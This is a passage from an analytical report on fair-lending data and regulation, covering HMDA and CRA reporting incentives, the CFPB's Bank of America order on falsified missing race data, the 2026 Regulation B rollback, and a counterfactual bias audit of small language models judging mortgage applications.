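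The bank might instead want to impress people who count applications from Black customers. It could encourage 250 more Black customers to apply, whether or not they qualified, and then refuse 150 of them. Its application count would rise by a quarter, but its refusal rate for Black applicants would climb to 28 percent. The two tricks push the refusal rate in opposite directions, so each is harder to use when the public can see both applications and refusals. The bank could still combine them by recruiting only applicants it was sure to approve, but an analyst with individual records could detect that from a sudden change in the applicants' incomes or credit scores.

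Banks may also consider the CRA when choosing which neighborhoods to serve. Its rules fixed a neighborhood's status for a decade at a time, so loans in a neighborhood that started the decade poor could keep counting toward a bank's CRA record after wealthier people moved in. *Bank adaptation to neighborhood change* examines this rule using HMDA records from 2004 to 2011. It finds that banks approved applications more often in the neighborhoods that were improving fastest, and that this tendency was stronger where the loans counted under the CRA. The extra effect reduced the share of applications not approved by 2 to 13 percent, which would lower a 20 percent share to between 19.6 and 17.4 percent.

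Rising house prices make loans in an improving neighborhood safer, so banks have good reason to lend there anyway. The larger effect in eligible neighborhoods suggests that banks were also lending strategically. Some of these loans may have gone to longtime residents who needed them, but a bank could also have earned credit by lending to affluent newcomers. A regulator can make this harder by updating the categories more often, although companies then have less time to plan for them.

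### Bank of America's missing answers

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Bank of America describes in detail a lender that reported less than the law required. The bank employed more than 4,500 loan officers and received over 300,000 mortgage applications a year. From 2016 to 2020, about three-quarters of applications came by phone. On these calls, loan officers had to read a script explaining that federal law required them to ask about race, ethnicity and sex, and that the applicant could decline to answer. They then had to read out every category and record the applicant's choices.

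If a phone applicant declined to answer, the loan officer recorded that the applicant had not provided the information. Many officers made this entry without asking the questions. In the register, these false entries look the same as true ones. The order does not give a motive, but reading out the whole list takes time, and some officers may have found the questions awkward.

In early 2013 the bank's analysts had found that loan officers at or near branches were recording no answer on about 13 percent of applications, compared with about 10 percent at other large banks. That July the bank began a monthly report on how often each of these officers did so. The middle column below shows the rate for the whole company.

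| Date | Applications without race or ethnicity | What the bank was doing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 13% | Starting the monthly report |
| Early 2016 | 6% | Still producing it |
| Within a year of stopping in 2016 | 9% | No monthly report |
| Start of 2020 | 17% | No monthly report |
| After the 2020 review | Close to the level before monitoring stopped | Monthly report again, more training and, from 2021, recorded calls |

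The rate fell under monitoring, rose when monitoring stopped, and fell again when it resumed. Applicants' willingness to answer could have changed over those seven years, but they had never heard of the internal report used for monitoring, so their willingness is unlikely to have changed direction both when monitoring stopped and when it resumed.

The monthly report also identified the loan officers responsible. In April 2016, officers in and near branches recorded no answer on an average of 3 percent of applications, but several had rates three or four times as high. The bank discontinued the report that year anyway. By early 2020, the company-wide rate was higher than those officers' rates had been in April 2016.

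A single customer complaint prompted the bank to review its practices in 2020. It found 113 loan officers who had recorded no race or ethnicity for any of their applicants from January through March. It later found about 290 more who had done the same in some three-month period between 2016 and 2021.

These records were suspicious because they were very unlikely to arise by chance. The average loan officer handled about 17 applications in three months. If each applicant had a 10 percent chance of declining to answer, the chance that all 17 would decline is one in a hundred million billion. But an officer with only two applicants would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of honestly recording no answers, and a few such records would be normal in a staff of 4,500. A company that uses this kind of screen should therefore set a minimum number of cases for each employee.

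The 113 officers also accounted for only a small part of the problem. At the average workload, they would have handled about 1,900 of the roughly 75,000 applications that quarter, or 2.5 percent, while the company-wide rate had risen by 11 percentage points since early 2016. Most of the increase must have come from other officers who sometimes skipped the questions, or from applicants who really did decline to answer. A review that looked only for officers at 100 percent would have missed most of the increase.

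### The bank's reply and the penalty

Bank of America agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying wrongdoing. According to Banking Dive, a spokesperson said the bank had properly collected the data on more than 99 percent of applications in the years under review. The spokesperson also said that the share of its applicants with no recorded race was below the industry average each year, and that the bank had improved its monitoring and training in 2020 and 2021.

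The bank's first claim, that officers handled 99 percent of applications properly, is hard to reconcile with the fall in the rate of missing answers. If the claim were true, officers would have made false entries on at most about 3,000 applications a year. But the rate's return from 17 percent to about 6 percent means roughly 33,000 fewer missing answers a year. Some of that drop could have come from officers reading the script more carefully and persuading reluctant applicants to answer, but this would have to explain nearly all of the drop for the bank's figure to be right. The comparison with other banks is also a weak defense, because their officers may have been skipping the questions too.

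The order accuses the bank of false reporting, not discrimination, but missing answers can hide discrimination. Suppose officers at the imagined bank, which refuses 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, record no race for 110 of the refused Black applicants. The register then has 90 refusals among 890 Black applicants, a rate of about 10 percent, which is about the same as for white applicants. Only 5.5 percent of the bank's applications would lack a race, which is less than Bank of America's rate when monitoring was working well.

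An analyst can check for this by comparing refusal rates for applications with and without a recorded race. In the example, every application with no recorded race was refused, which would be an obvious warning. The same check can't detect lenders discouraging people from applying, because that leaves nothing in the register to compare.

Regulators had most of what they needed to notice the problem, but useful data does not help unless someone is responsible for checking it. Bank of America filed its register every February or March, and anyone with the file could have calculated the share of applications with no race recorded. Since 2018 lenders have also had to report an identification number for each loan officer, which the agencies see but the public does not. An agency could have used it to list the officers who recorded no race on any application, but according to the order, the bank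 found the problem in its own review.

The order required the bank to maintain the monthly reports it had restarted in 2020, record phone applications, and audit a sample of the recordings. If an officer exceeded the bank's target rate for missing answers three months in a row, the bank had to review all of that officer's phone applications. An officer trying to meet the target can guess an applicant's race, and the guess will look like a real answer in the register. Only a recording of the call, or a later question to the applicant, would reveal the guess.

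Some loan officers had already found a way around one of the new controls. In 2023 the bank told officers to flag each call on which they had collected the information. According to the CFPB's findings, the bank audited the flagged calls and found that some officers had not asked the questions. A company that deploys AI could have similar trouble with any report that relies on staff to say they carried out a step, such as reviewing a system's recommendation before acting on it. A later section describes companies that misreported crashes of automated vehicles.

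The penalty works out at about $6 for each application the bank received in the seven years of data at issue. That is more than ten times the 47 cents per application that the CFPB estimated the 2018 requirements added to a large lender's costs. But the bank itself had reported the problem to the government in 2020, and much of the evidence came from its own monitoring. Some companies may avoid internal checks if they expect the results to be used as evidence against them. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring the checks, as this order did, and by being more lenient with companies that report problems early.

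### How common missing race data have been

Applications without a recorded race were common long before this case. Dietrich (2001), in *Missing Race Data in HMDA*, measured them nationwide from 1993 to 1999 for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The last two columns cover applications that lenders coded as taken by mail or telephone. Dietrich assumes this code also covered internet applications.

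| Loan type | Race missing, 1993 | Race missing, 1999 | Missing on remote applications, 1993 | Missing on remote applications, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional purchase | 11.4% | 19.1% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Conventional refinancing | 12.0% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 30.2% |
| Conventional home improvement | 16.9% | 31.9% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| FHA purchase | 21.7% | 23.2% | 2.3% | 7.2% |

Remote applications account for most of the increase in missing race data. For conventional refinancing, the share of applications without race data rose by 26.8 percentage points, and remote applications contributed 24.2 of those points. First Union, which was promoting internet lending, lacked race data for almost 90 percent of its applications in 1999. Much of this was legal because the rules at the time didn't require lenders to ask about race over the phone. Lenders did have to ask by the period the Bank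 of America order covers.

These figures overstate how many applicants declined to answer. Dietrich counted race as missing if the lender recorded it as "other", and lenders did not have to give the race of borrowers whose loans they had bought from another company. Brokers, who handled about half of all mortgages, were another source of missing data. HMDA didn't apply to them, and the rules were vague about whether a lender had to find out an applicant's race when the broker had left it out.

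Dietrich also listed fraud as a possible reason and thought it was probably rare, while acknowledging that nobody could measure it. But Bank of America compared its employees with one another and found that hundreds had made false entries. Dietrich could not make that comparison with the HMDA records of the 1990s.

The missing data were not random. Applications with a recorded race led to a loan more often than those without, and Dietrich found signs that race was more likely to be missing for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. The first stage of a fair-lending examination may therefore understate racial gaps in refusals, and the statistical model of a bank's decisions that examiners build later may overstate the effect of race. Examiners who drop the incomplete records, as most did, can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

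There is little evidence on more recent years. The main figures are Bank of America's estimate of about 10 percent at other large banks in early 2013 and the 11.9 percent in Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's data for 2018 and 2019. They suggest that the problem has remained large enough to affect comparisons between groups, but they don't establish a trend because they are based on different lenders and definitions from Dietrich's.

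### Thresholds and the 2018 exemption

A lender can also avoid reporting by staying small. In 1998, according to Dietrich, HMDA exempted banks with less than $29 million in assets and most mortgage companies that made fewer than 100 home-purchase loans a year. Today, a lender must report its ordinary mortgages if it made at least 25 of them in each of the two previous years.

The CFPB raised that threshold to 100 in 2020, which excused many small lenders from filing at all. In October 2022 Inside Mortgage Finance reported that a judge had found the change partly arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly justified. The threshold for ordinary mortgages then went back to 25.

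Congress created a partial exemption in 2018. Banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages a year still have to file, but most can leave out the newer fields, such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. Those with a poor record under the Community Reinvestment Act lose the exemption, and mortgage companies do not qualify for it.

The public can therefore still see whom an exempt bank refuses, but has much less information about why. Researchers studying these banks are in much the same position as before 2018. A small bank with a large raw disparity also loses a chance to defend itself, because nobody can check from its register whether applicants' credit explains the gap.

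The exemptions removed little data nationally, because small lenders are numerous but make few of the country's mortgages. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2021 that the exemptions had a minimal effect on the data available. Few exempt banks would individually have enough applications for a reliable comparison.

A national average can hide a larger local loss of data. If ten exempt banks each make 300 loans in a rural region, the 3,000 loans together would be enough to study, but analysts would have no credit scores for them. A reporting threshold for AI should account for this, because a company with few users nationally could still make most of the decisions in one town or occupation.

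### Banks just under $250 million

The best evidence that banks change their size to avoid regulation comes from the CRA. The 1995 reforms gave banks with assets under $250 million a simpler examination, while larger banks faced fuller tests and had to report more data. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study that found significantly more banks just below that threshold from 1996 to 2004 than the overall distribution of bank sizes would predict.

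Researchers who study taxes use the same method and call it measuring the excess mass. They fit a smooth curve to the number of banks at each size, leaving out sizes near the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many banks should be near it. If the curve predicts 40 banks between $240 million and $250 million and there are 60, the excess is 20. Some of those 20 have probably held back their growth or moved assets elsewhere.

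Banks could cluster at a round number for other reasons, so the researchers ran two checks. They found no clustering at $250 million between 1986 and 1993, before the reforms, and none at $150 million or $350 million, where the CRA rules did not change. Both results point to the regulation as the cause.

Slower growth means lost profit, so a bank that chooses to stay under the threshold must expect the extra regulation to cost more than the growth is worth. That cost includes tougher examinations and perhaps pressure to make loans that the bank would rather not make, so it doesn't measure the cost of reporting alone. Reporting HMDA's extra fields may cost too little to make many lenders limit their business, at least if the CFPB's estimate of $42 per application for a typical small lender is about right. At 500 applications a year, that comes to $21,000.

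A regulator can weaken the incentive to stay below the threshold by phasing in duties as an organisation grows, so that no single loan or customer brings a large new cost. It can also base the threshold on something hard to adjust. A bank can sell assets before year-end, and an AI deployer could divide its business among subsidiaries unless the rule counted them together.

### What the 2018 changes did to lending

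There is little direct evidence on whether the 2018 form, or the exemption from it, changed how lenders treat applicants. The gap that finances do not explain was much smaller in 2018 and 2019 than in Boston in 1990, but that can't be an effect of the new form, which had only just come into use. All large lenders began reporting the new fields at the same time, so they can't be compared with similar lenders that did not have to report them.

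The exemption allows a better test. Banks on both sides of the 500-loan line still report refusals by race, so a researcher could compare how their raw disparities changed after 2018. If the fuller form made lenders more careful, disparities should have narrowed more at banks just above the line. The researcher would first have to check for banks that had deliberately stayed below it, since they may differ from the rest in other ways. Many banks would also have too few Black or Hispanic applicants to measure individually, so the study could detect only a fairly large effect across the banks as a group.

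## Why lenders acted on the numbers

HMDA records can show that a lender's decisions changed, but not why. The people who run fair-lending programs can at least describe what they were responding to. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) contacted more than 100 people through their own professional networks and referrals, and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Each interview lasted up to an hour, and the researchers promised not to identify participants or their employers.

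The sample is not representative. It includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and people at careless lenders were probably less willing to talk. Participants also had legal reasons to be guarded and may have wanted to present their work favorably. The interviews are good evidence of how the programs worked and what staff believed motivated them, but they don't measure whether lenders treated applicants more fairly as a result.

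### What a fair-lending program does

Every participant who worked at a lender subject to the fair-lending laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. The team usually starts by rating each model's risk. A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what price, gets the most thorough review.

Next, staff review the model's inputs. They look for protected traits such as race, for variables with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, and for variables so closely correlated with a protected trait that they could stand in for it. A former regulator described lenders sorting variables into red, yellow and green lists. They keep red variables out of their models, analyse yellow ones further and accept green ones.

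For the riskiest models, the team also compares results between groups. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by a comparison group's. The imagined bank that refuses 20 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants has a ratio of 80/90, or 0.89. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the bank passes by that rule of thumb, although it refuses Black applicants twice as often as white applicants. The choice of measure therefore matters, and participants complained that regulators had never told them which measures or cut-offs to use.

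One lender used a much weaker test, considering a model low-risk if the default rates it predicted for each group were no worse than the group's past rates. But past defaults partly reflect how lenders treated people. If a lender overcharged one group, as the Justice Department alleged of Countrywide, people in that group had larger payments to make and probably defaulted more often. Anyone using this test would treat those extra defaults as a neutral fact about the borrowers.

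If the results show a disparity, many teams look for a less discriminatory model, meaning one that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. They usually retrain the model without one input at a time, so 30 times for a model with 30 inputs, and check whether any version narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. Several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models. When many inputs overlap, the remaining ones can supply most of the information in the missing one. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the original.

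### Examinations more than lawsuits

Participants said they did this work mainly because of routine examinations. A lawyer at one lender said its team searched for less discriminatory models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of worry about lawsuits. Examiners return regularly, whether or not anyone has complained, and expect to see records of the search. A lawsuit requires an applicant who suspects discrimination and can find evidence of it. Penalties against other lenders still had some effect, because fair-lending staff cited new settlements when they argued for higher standards at their own companies.

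Examiners' expectations also limited the testing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age, religion, national origin and other traits, but one engineer reported that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

Fair-lending staff spend much of their time preparing for examinations, so they may overrate how much examinations matter. The study also compares examinations with lawsuits rather than with bad publicity, so it does not show how much lenders feared another newspaper series like Dedman's. But a vendor's experience in insurance supports the participants' account. The vendor had seen no regular bias testing there and did not expect insurers to start unless the law required it.

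Examinations alone are not enough, however. Atlanta's banks had examiners in the 1980s too, but an examination gives a lender little reason to change if the examiner isn't looking for discrimination.

### Advice that managers could decline

A fair-lending team can recommend a less discriminatory model, but business managers decide whether to use it. They weigh the cost of the change against the legal risk of keeping the original. According to one engineer, company policy allowed an executive to reject the recommendation and accept that risk.

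Tiny differences in accuracy could decide these disputes. Some lenders judge a model by its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures how well its scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay, on a scale from 0 to 1. One vendor described modelers who would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49 because the original scored 0.50, a loss of 2 percent. The vendor pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by more than that over time, by 2.5 or even 5 percent, before they retrain it.

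Fear of disparate treatment claims also made it harder to fix models. To avoid any suggestion that a model used race, many lenders kept race data from the people who built their models, and some also withheld the results of disparate impact tests. An engineer at one lender recalled that builders were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its builders a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect infer the demographic data.

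Without clear guidance on what counted as an adequate search, some teams experimented with stronger methods and others did the minimum. One engineer thought many lenders mainly wanted a search they could show to a regulator. One lawyer's bank often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them as standard practice.

### How much of this was due to reporting

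These programs inspect models as well as outcomes, so the mortgage record doesn't show the effect of outcome reporting alone. HMDA reporting, examinations, input reviews and automated underwriting could all have helped narrow the unexplained gap in refusals since the Boston study.

HMDA does not cover credit cards or car loans, and lenders generally have no record of those applicants' race. To test their credit models for racial disparities, lenders estimate race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A CFPB white paper on the method gave many lenders the confidence to use it. Supervision can therefore lead lenders to measure outcomes even where no law requires them to report, although the estimates are imperfect and the public doesn't see the results.

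### The 2026 change to the credit rule

Supervision depends on regulators' priorities, which can change quickly. In April 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Black and colleagues note that the CFPB had already announced in a memo that it would not pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence".

A year later, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the credit discrimination statute and had recognised such claims since 1977. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the agency had told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.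 Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact.

For example, if Bank A from the first section, which applies the same strict debt rule to everyone, made car loans, a CFPB examiner could once have asked whether the rule predicted repayment well and whether a less harmful rule would work as well. Under the new policy, the examiner has no reason to ask. Bank B, which holds Black applicants to a stricter standard, is still breaking the law. But an examiner who wants direct evidence of intent may not follow up on the statistics that would first reveal the violation.

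Mortgage applicants keep more protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the Act still does, even though the housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. Several states, including California, Massachusetts and New York, also have strong credit discrimination laws.

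The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which used to cover a lender's "acts or practices" and now covers only statements and images. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the old version let regulators act against lenders that avoided advertising or opening branches in Black neighborhoods. A redlining screen can still detect the resulting shortage of applications, but regulators now have a weaker basis for acting on it.

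### The arguments over disparate impact

The credit statute forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that includes disparate impact. In the 2015 housing case, the Court relied heavily on wording about the consequences of an action, such as a ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB argues that the credit statute has no similar wording.

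Opponents reply that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report recommended *Griggs* as a guide to the credit statute. They also point out that the Court applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that this section, unlike the credit statute, exempts property appraisers, and that the exemption would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact.

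Lower courts have so far favored the opponents of the CFPB's reading. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit statute covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The agency gives these rulings little weight because they barely discuss the statute's text. But its reading does not bind judges, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that courts, not agencies, ultimately decide what a statute means.

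The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB worries that fear of disparate impact claims leads lenders to consider race when they set policies and deters them from trying new ones. Some lenders complained that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently, which fits what interview participants said about the lack of guidance. Opponents of the change argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

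One anonymous commenter predicted that banks would keep their programs much as they were, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. In Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, lawyers likewise advise lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis. The interviews give some reason to doubt the commenter's prediction, since participants had worried much less about lawsuits than about examiners. If they were right about their own motives, testing should decline most for credit cards, car loans and other products outside the Fair Housing Act.

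Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two nonprofit groups and two private fair-lending consultancies filed the first in Washington in May 2026, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled into December, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second suit on October 29.

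### Cuts to small-business loan data

Regulators have also reduced what lenders must report about small businesses. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to report applications for credit from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses, much as HMDA does for mortgages. The CFPB did not complete a rule until 2023, and lawsuits then delayed it. In May 2026, before reporting had begun, the agency replaced it with a narrower version. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* and the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule* (2026) describe the main changes.

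| Feature | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business loans a lender must make in each of two years before it has to report | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loan prices and reasons for refusal | Included | Left out |
| Farm loans and merchant cash advances | Included | Left out |
| Race and ethnicity | Detailed categories | Broad categories |
| Few applicants answer the demographic questions | A sign that the lender discouraged answers | Not automatically a sign of discouragement |

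Lenders will start collecting the data in January 2028 and file their first reports in 2029, nineteen years after Congress passed the law. The CFPB has put off deciding what to publish until it has at least a year of data, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), which proposed the cuts, argued that a modest start would improve data quality and avoid disrupting credit to small firms. The agency expected smaller lenders to struggle with a complex form and cited HMDA's gradual growth over 50 years as a precedent.

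The precedent also supports collecting fuller data. HMDA data expanded slowly and still lacked prices while subprime lending grew. Without prices, an overpriced business loan will count only as an approval. That makes the data less useful for enforcing fair-lending law, one of the two purposes Congress gave for collecting it. The loss of refusal reasons matters less, because the reasons that mortgage lenders reported explained little of the racial gap. The change on response rates weakens the incentive to ask the demographic questions properly, which many of Bank of America's loan officers had failed to do.

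### Judging AI by its results

Laws on AI discrimination may run into the same dispute over disparate impact. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, surveys 75 federal and state bills and laws. More than 80 percent of them regulate a system's outputs, such as by requiring companies to test, audit, report or adjust its results. This approach is attractive because an AI system's results are easy to observe, while its intent may be impossible to establish. The chapter warns that doubts about disparate impact could extend to these measures, because that doctrine is their closest counterpart in existing law.

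Some of the doubts come from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. A city threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates, and it feared a disparate impact claim. A group of mostly white firefighters sued for intentional discrimination and won. A company that found a racial gap in its AI system's decisions and adjusted the system to close it might face a similar claim. The chapter argues that courts should read *Ricci* narrowly, so that organisations can correct biased systems, whether software or people make the decisions.

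This problem affects the duty to report less than it affects what companies do after reporting. A company can count its decisions and disclose the totals without treating anyone differently. But if no regulator can make it justify a gap between groups, and closing the gap carries its own legal risk, the company may do nothing with the figures. The problem is also specific to discrimination, because a regulator can act on physical injuries or dangerous medical advice without first comparing groups.

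## Tests of lending models before use

Fair-lending teams at many lenders check a model's list of inputs before the model decides on any real application. The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that this check fails for machine learning, in which software uses past loans to derive its own rules for predicting default. If regulators could predict a model's disparities from its list of inputs, they would have less need to collect data on outcomes.

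In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) built an imaginary lender from the mortgage applications that the Boston Fed collected for 1990. Those records show whether lenders refused each applicant but not whether borrowers repaid, so they simulated defaults by estimating each applicant's default risk from the lenders' decisions and scaling the results to match known default rates. They then trained a standard algorithm on 2,000 simulated clients, with about 50 facts on each, and used it to predict the risk of 2,000 new ones. The imaginary lender set its prices by predicted risk.

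### Why removing race may not narrow the gap

The simulation in *Big Data and Discrimination* compares three versions of the algorithm. One uses race, another leaves it out, and the last also leaves out the ten facts most closely correlated with race. Removing race alone made little difference to the gaps in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Also removing the ten facts narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

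The main reason is that the groups differ in characteristics that predict default. Gillis and Spiess assumed that race itself had no effect on default, so the gaps in their simulation came from the applicants' other characteristics. Munnell and colleagues had also found that finances and other recorded facts explained more than half of the gap in refusals in the real decisions.

An algorithm may also be able to infer an applicant's race from other facts, even if each is only a weak clue. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another have some trait. A guess about a person's group based on that trait alone will be right 60 percent of the time. With 25 unrelated traits of this kind, a guess based on the majority of them will be right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 traits, about 98 percent. Real traits overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a reviewer who checks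 each input separately could still approve all 101.

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) used the Boston data to test how well an algorithm could predict two traits that credit law protects. Accuracy was measured as the chance that the algorithm gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the Boston median and 0.90 for marital status. The algorithm used mostly ordinary mortgage data, and a lender that also had people's shopping records could probably predict both traits more accurately.

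Removing inputs also makes a model less accurate. It can't distinguish applicants as well, so its predictions move toward the average. Gillis partly attributes the smaller gap in the third version to this. A lender that knew nothing about its applicants would have no racial gap in prices, but it would charge its safest and riskiest borrowers the same price.

In some cases, leaving out race makes the gap wider. Gillis gives the example of a lender that uses college attendance to judge ability, when colleges have discriminated against minority applicants. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which 6 percent of each group would default:

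| | Share of white applicants | Their default rate | Share of minority applicants | Their default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended college | 50% | 3.6% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Did not attend | 50% | 8.4% | 75% | 6.8% |

In this example, minority applicants without a degree are safer than white applicants without one because colleges rejected more of the able minority students. If the lender has 900 white and 100 minority applicants, a model without race will assign everyone without a degree a risk of about 8.2 percent. Its average prediction will be 5.9 percent for white applicants and 7.0 percent for minority applicants. A model that used race would correctly predict an average of 6 percent for both groups. Gillis doubts that the law would allow a lender to use race this way, and warns that including race would not always narrow the gap, so the effect is hard to predict from the list of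 inputs.

### Testing a pricing rule on a realistic population

Gillis therefore proposes testing the prices a model produces. The lender first settles on its inputs and algorithm. A regulator then applies the finished pricing rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers and compares the prices for different groups. The regulator can keep this set secret so that the lender can't tune its model to the test.

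An automated pricing rule exists before anyone has borrowed under it, so a regulator can examine its results before release, as part of a development audit. These results are only predictions of what will happen in use. With human loan officers, a regulator had to wait for actual prices. Gillis calls this pre-release examination "outcome testing". It differs from Becker's outcome test, which uses repayment, and from outcome reporting, which covers decisions about real people.

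The borrowers in the test need to resemble the people who will apply. Bank A from the first section, which refuses 30 percent of heavily indebted applicants and 5 percent of others, refuses its real Black applicants twice as often as its white ones. If 30 percent of both groups in the test population had heavy debts, the bank would refuse 12.5 percent of each group and the test would show no disparity. HMDA records could supply a more realistic population, so outcome reporting by existing lenders can make tests of new models more accurate.

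Gillis suggests two ways to judge the results. One is to compare people who are alike in the respects that should matter, as an analyst does when measuring a residual disparity. Gillis regards the choice of those respects as a question of values that data can't settle. The other is to check whether the new model widens or narrows gaps compared with the lender's existing method. This avoids holding software to a stricter standard than the people it replaces, but if the old method was unfair, a new one could pass while being almost as unfair.

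The CFPB tried something like the second approach with Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. In 2019 it published Upstart's comparison of its own model with a hypothetical traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower. These overall figures don't show whether racial gaps narrowed. Gillis also cites Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who predicted that machine learning would slightly narrow racial gaps in approvals but widen gaps in interest rates. A test that covered only approvals would miss the wider gaps in interest rates, as HMDA data did before 2004.

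Others still prefer to check inputs. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, warns that policies based on outputs may encourage illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would reject. It proposes a statistical test for each input. As Gillis describes it, the test separates the part of an input that predicts creditworthiness from the rest. If the rest is correlated with race, the lender can't use the input.

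College attendance in the table above would fail, because minority applicants are less likely to have attended than equally able white applicants. If it were the lender's only input, banning it would eliminate the gap, but the lender would then have to treat everyone as a 6 percent risk, and reliable borrowers would pay for the others' defaults. Gillis thinks even ordinary credit data might fail, which could make individual pricing impossible. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how much accuracy a regulator will give up.

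Neither of Gillis's studies shows how large the gaps would be at a real lender, because both use defaults simulated from the decisions of lenders whom Munnell and colleagues suspected of bias. The simulations are better evidence for the narrower claim that a list of a model's inputs is a poor guide to its results.

### The same application in two neighborhoods

A counterfactual test compares a system's decisions on two cases that differ in only one respect. Kline and colleagues tested employers this way by changing the names on job applications. The test is much easier to run on a language model, which can read thousands of applications in a short time.

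Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran such a test with real mortgage applications from the 2023 HMDA data. They chose applications for conventional home-purchase loans that lenders had refused in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each property was in a census tract where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30 percent were Asian. For each one, the researchers made a second version of the application with the details of a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income.

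The two versions had the same income, loan amount, debt ratio and loan size relative to the home's value. They differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area's and the percentage of tract residents who belonged to minority groups. Neither version gave the applicant's race. Because both tract figures changed, the test measures their combined effect, although the matching kept the difference in tract income small.

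This produced 8,373 pairs. The researchers gave both versions to four open models under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Three were general-purpose, and the fourth, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, had extra training in finance. Each model had to approve or refuse the application and, if it refused, choose from the nine standard reasons on the HMDA form.

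The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of the applications in their original form and 34.0 percent when the same applicants were buying in a mostly white tract. To check whether chance could explain such gaps, the researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that received different decisions:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of applications that the model refused only in the minority tract, and c is the number it refused only in the white tract. Pairs with the same decision in both tracts don't show any effect of the neighborhood. There were 373 pairs for Hispanic tracts in New York, so b − c was about 77, which gives a z of at least about 4 whatever b and c were.

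Each model had 15 comparisons, one for each combination of five states and three types of tract. When the models were given no instruction about fairness, the gap was significant in all 15 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Llama-Open-Finance-8B and 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B had significant gaps in only two, both under 3 percentage points. Extra training in finance did not remove the problem. A regulator who tested only Mistral-7B might have concluded that there was no problem.

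### Different reasons for the same decision

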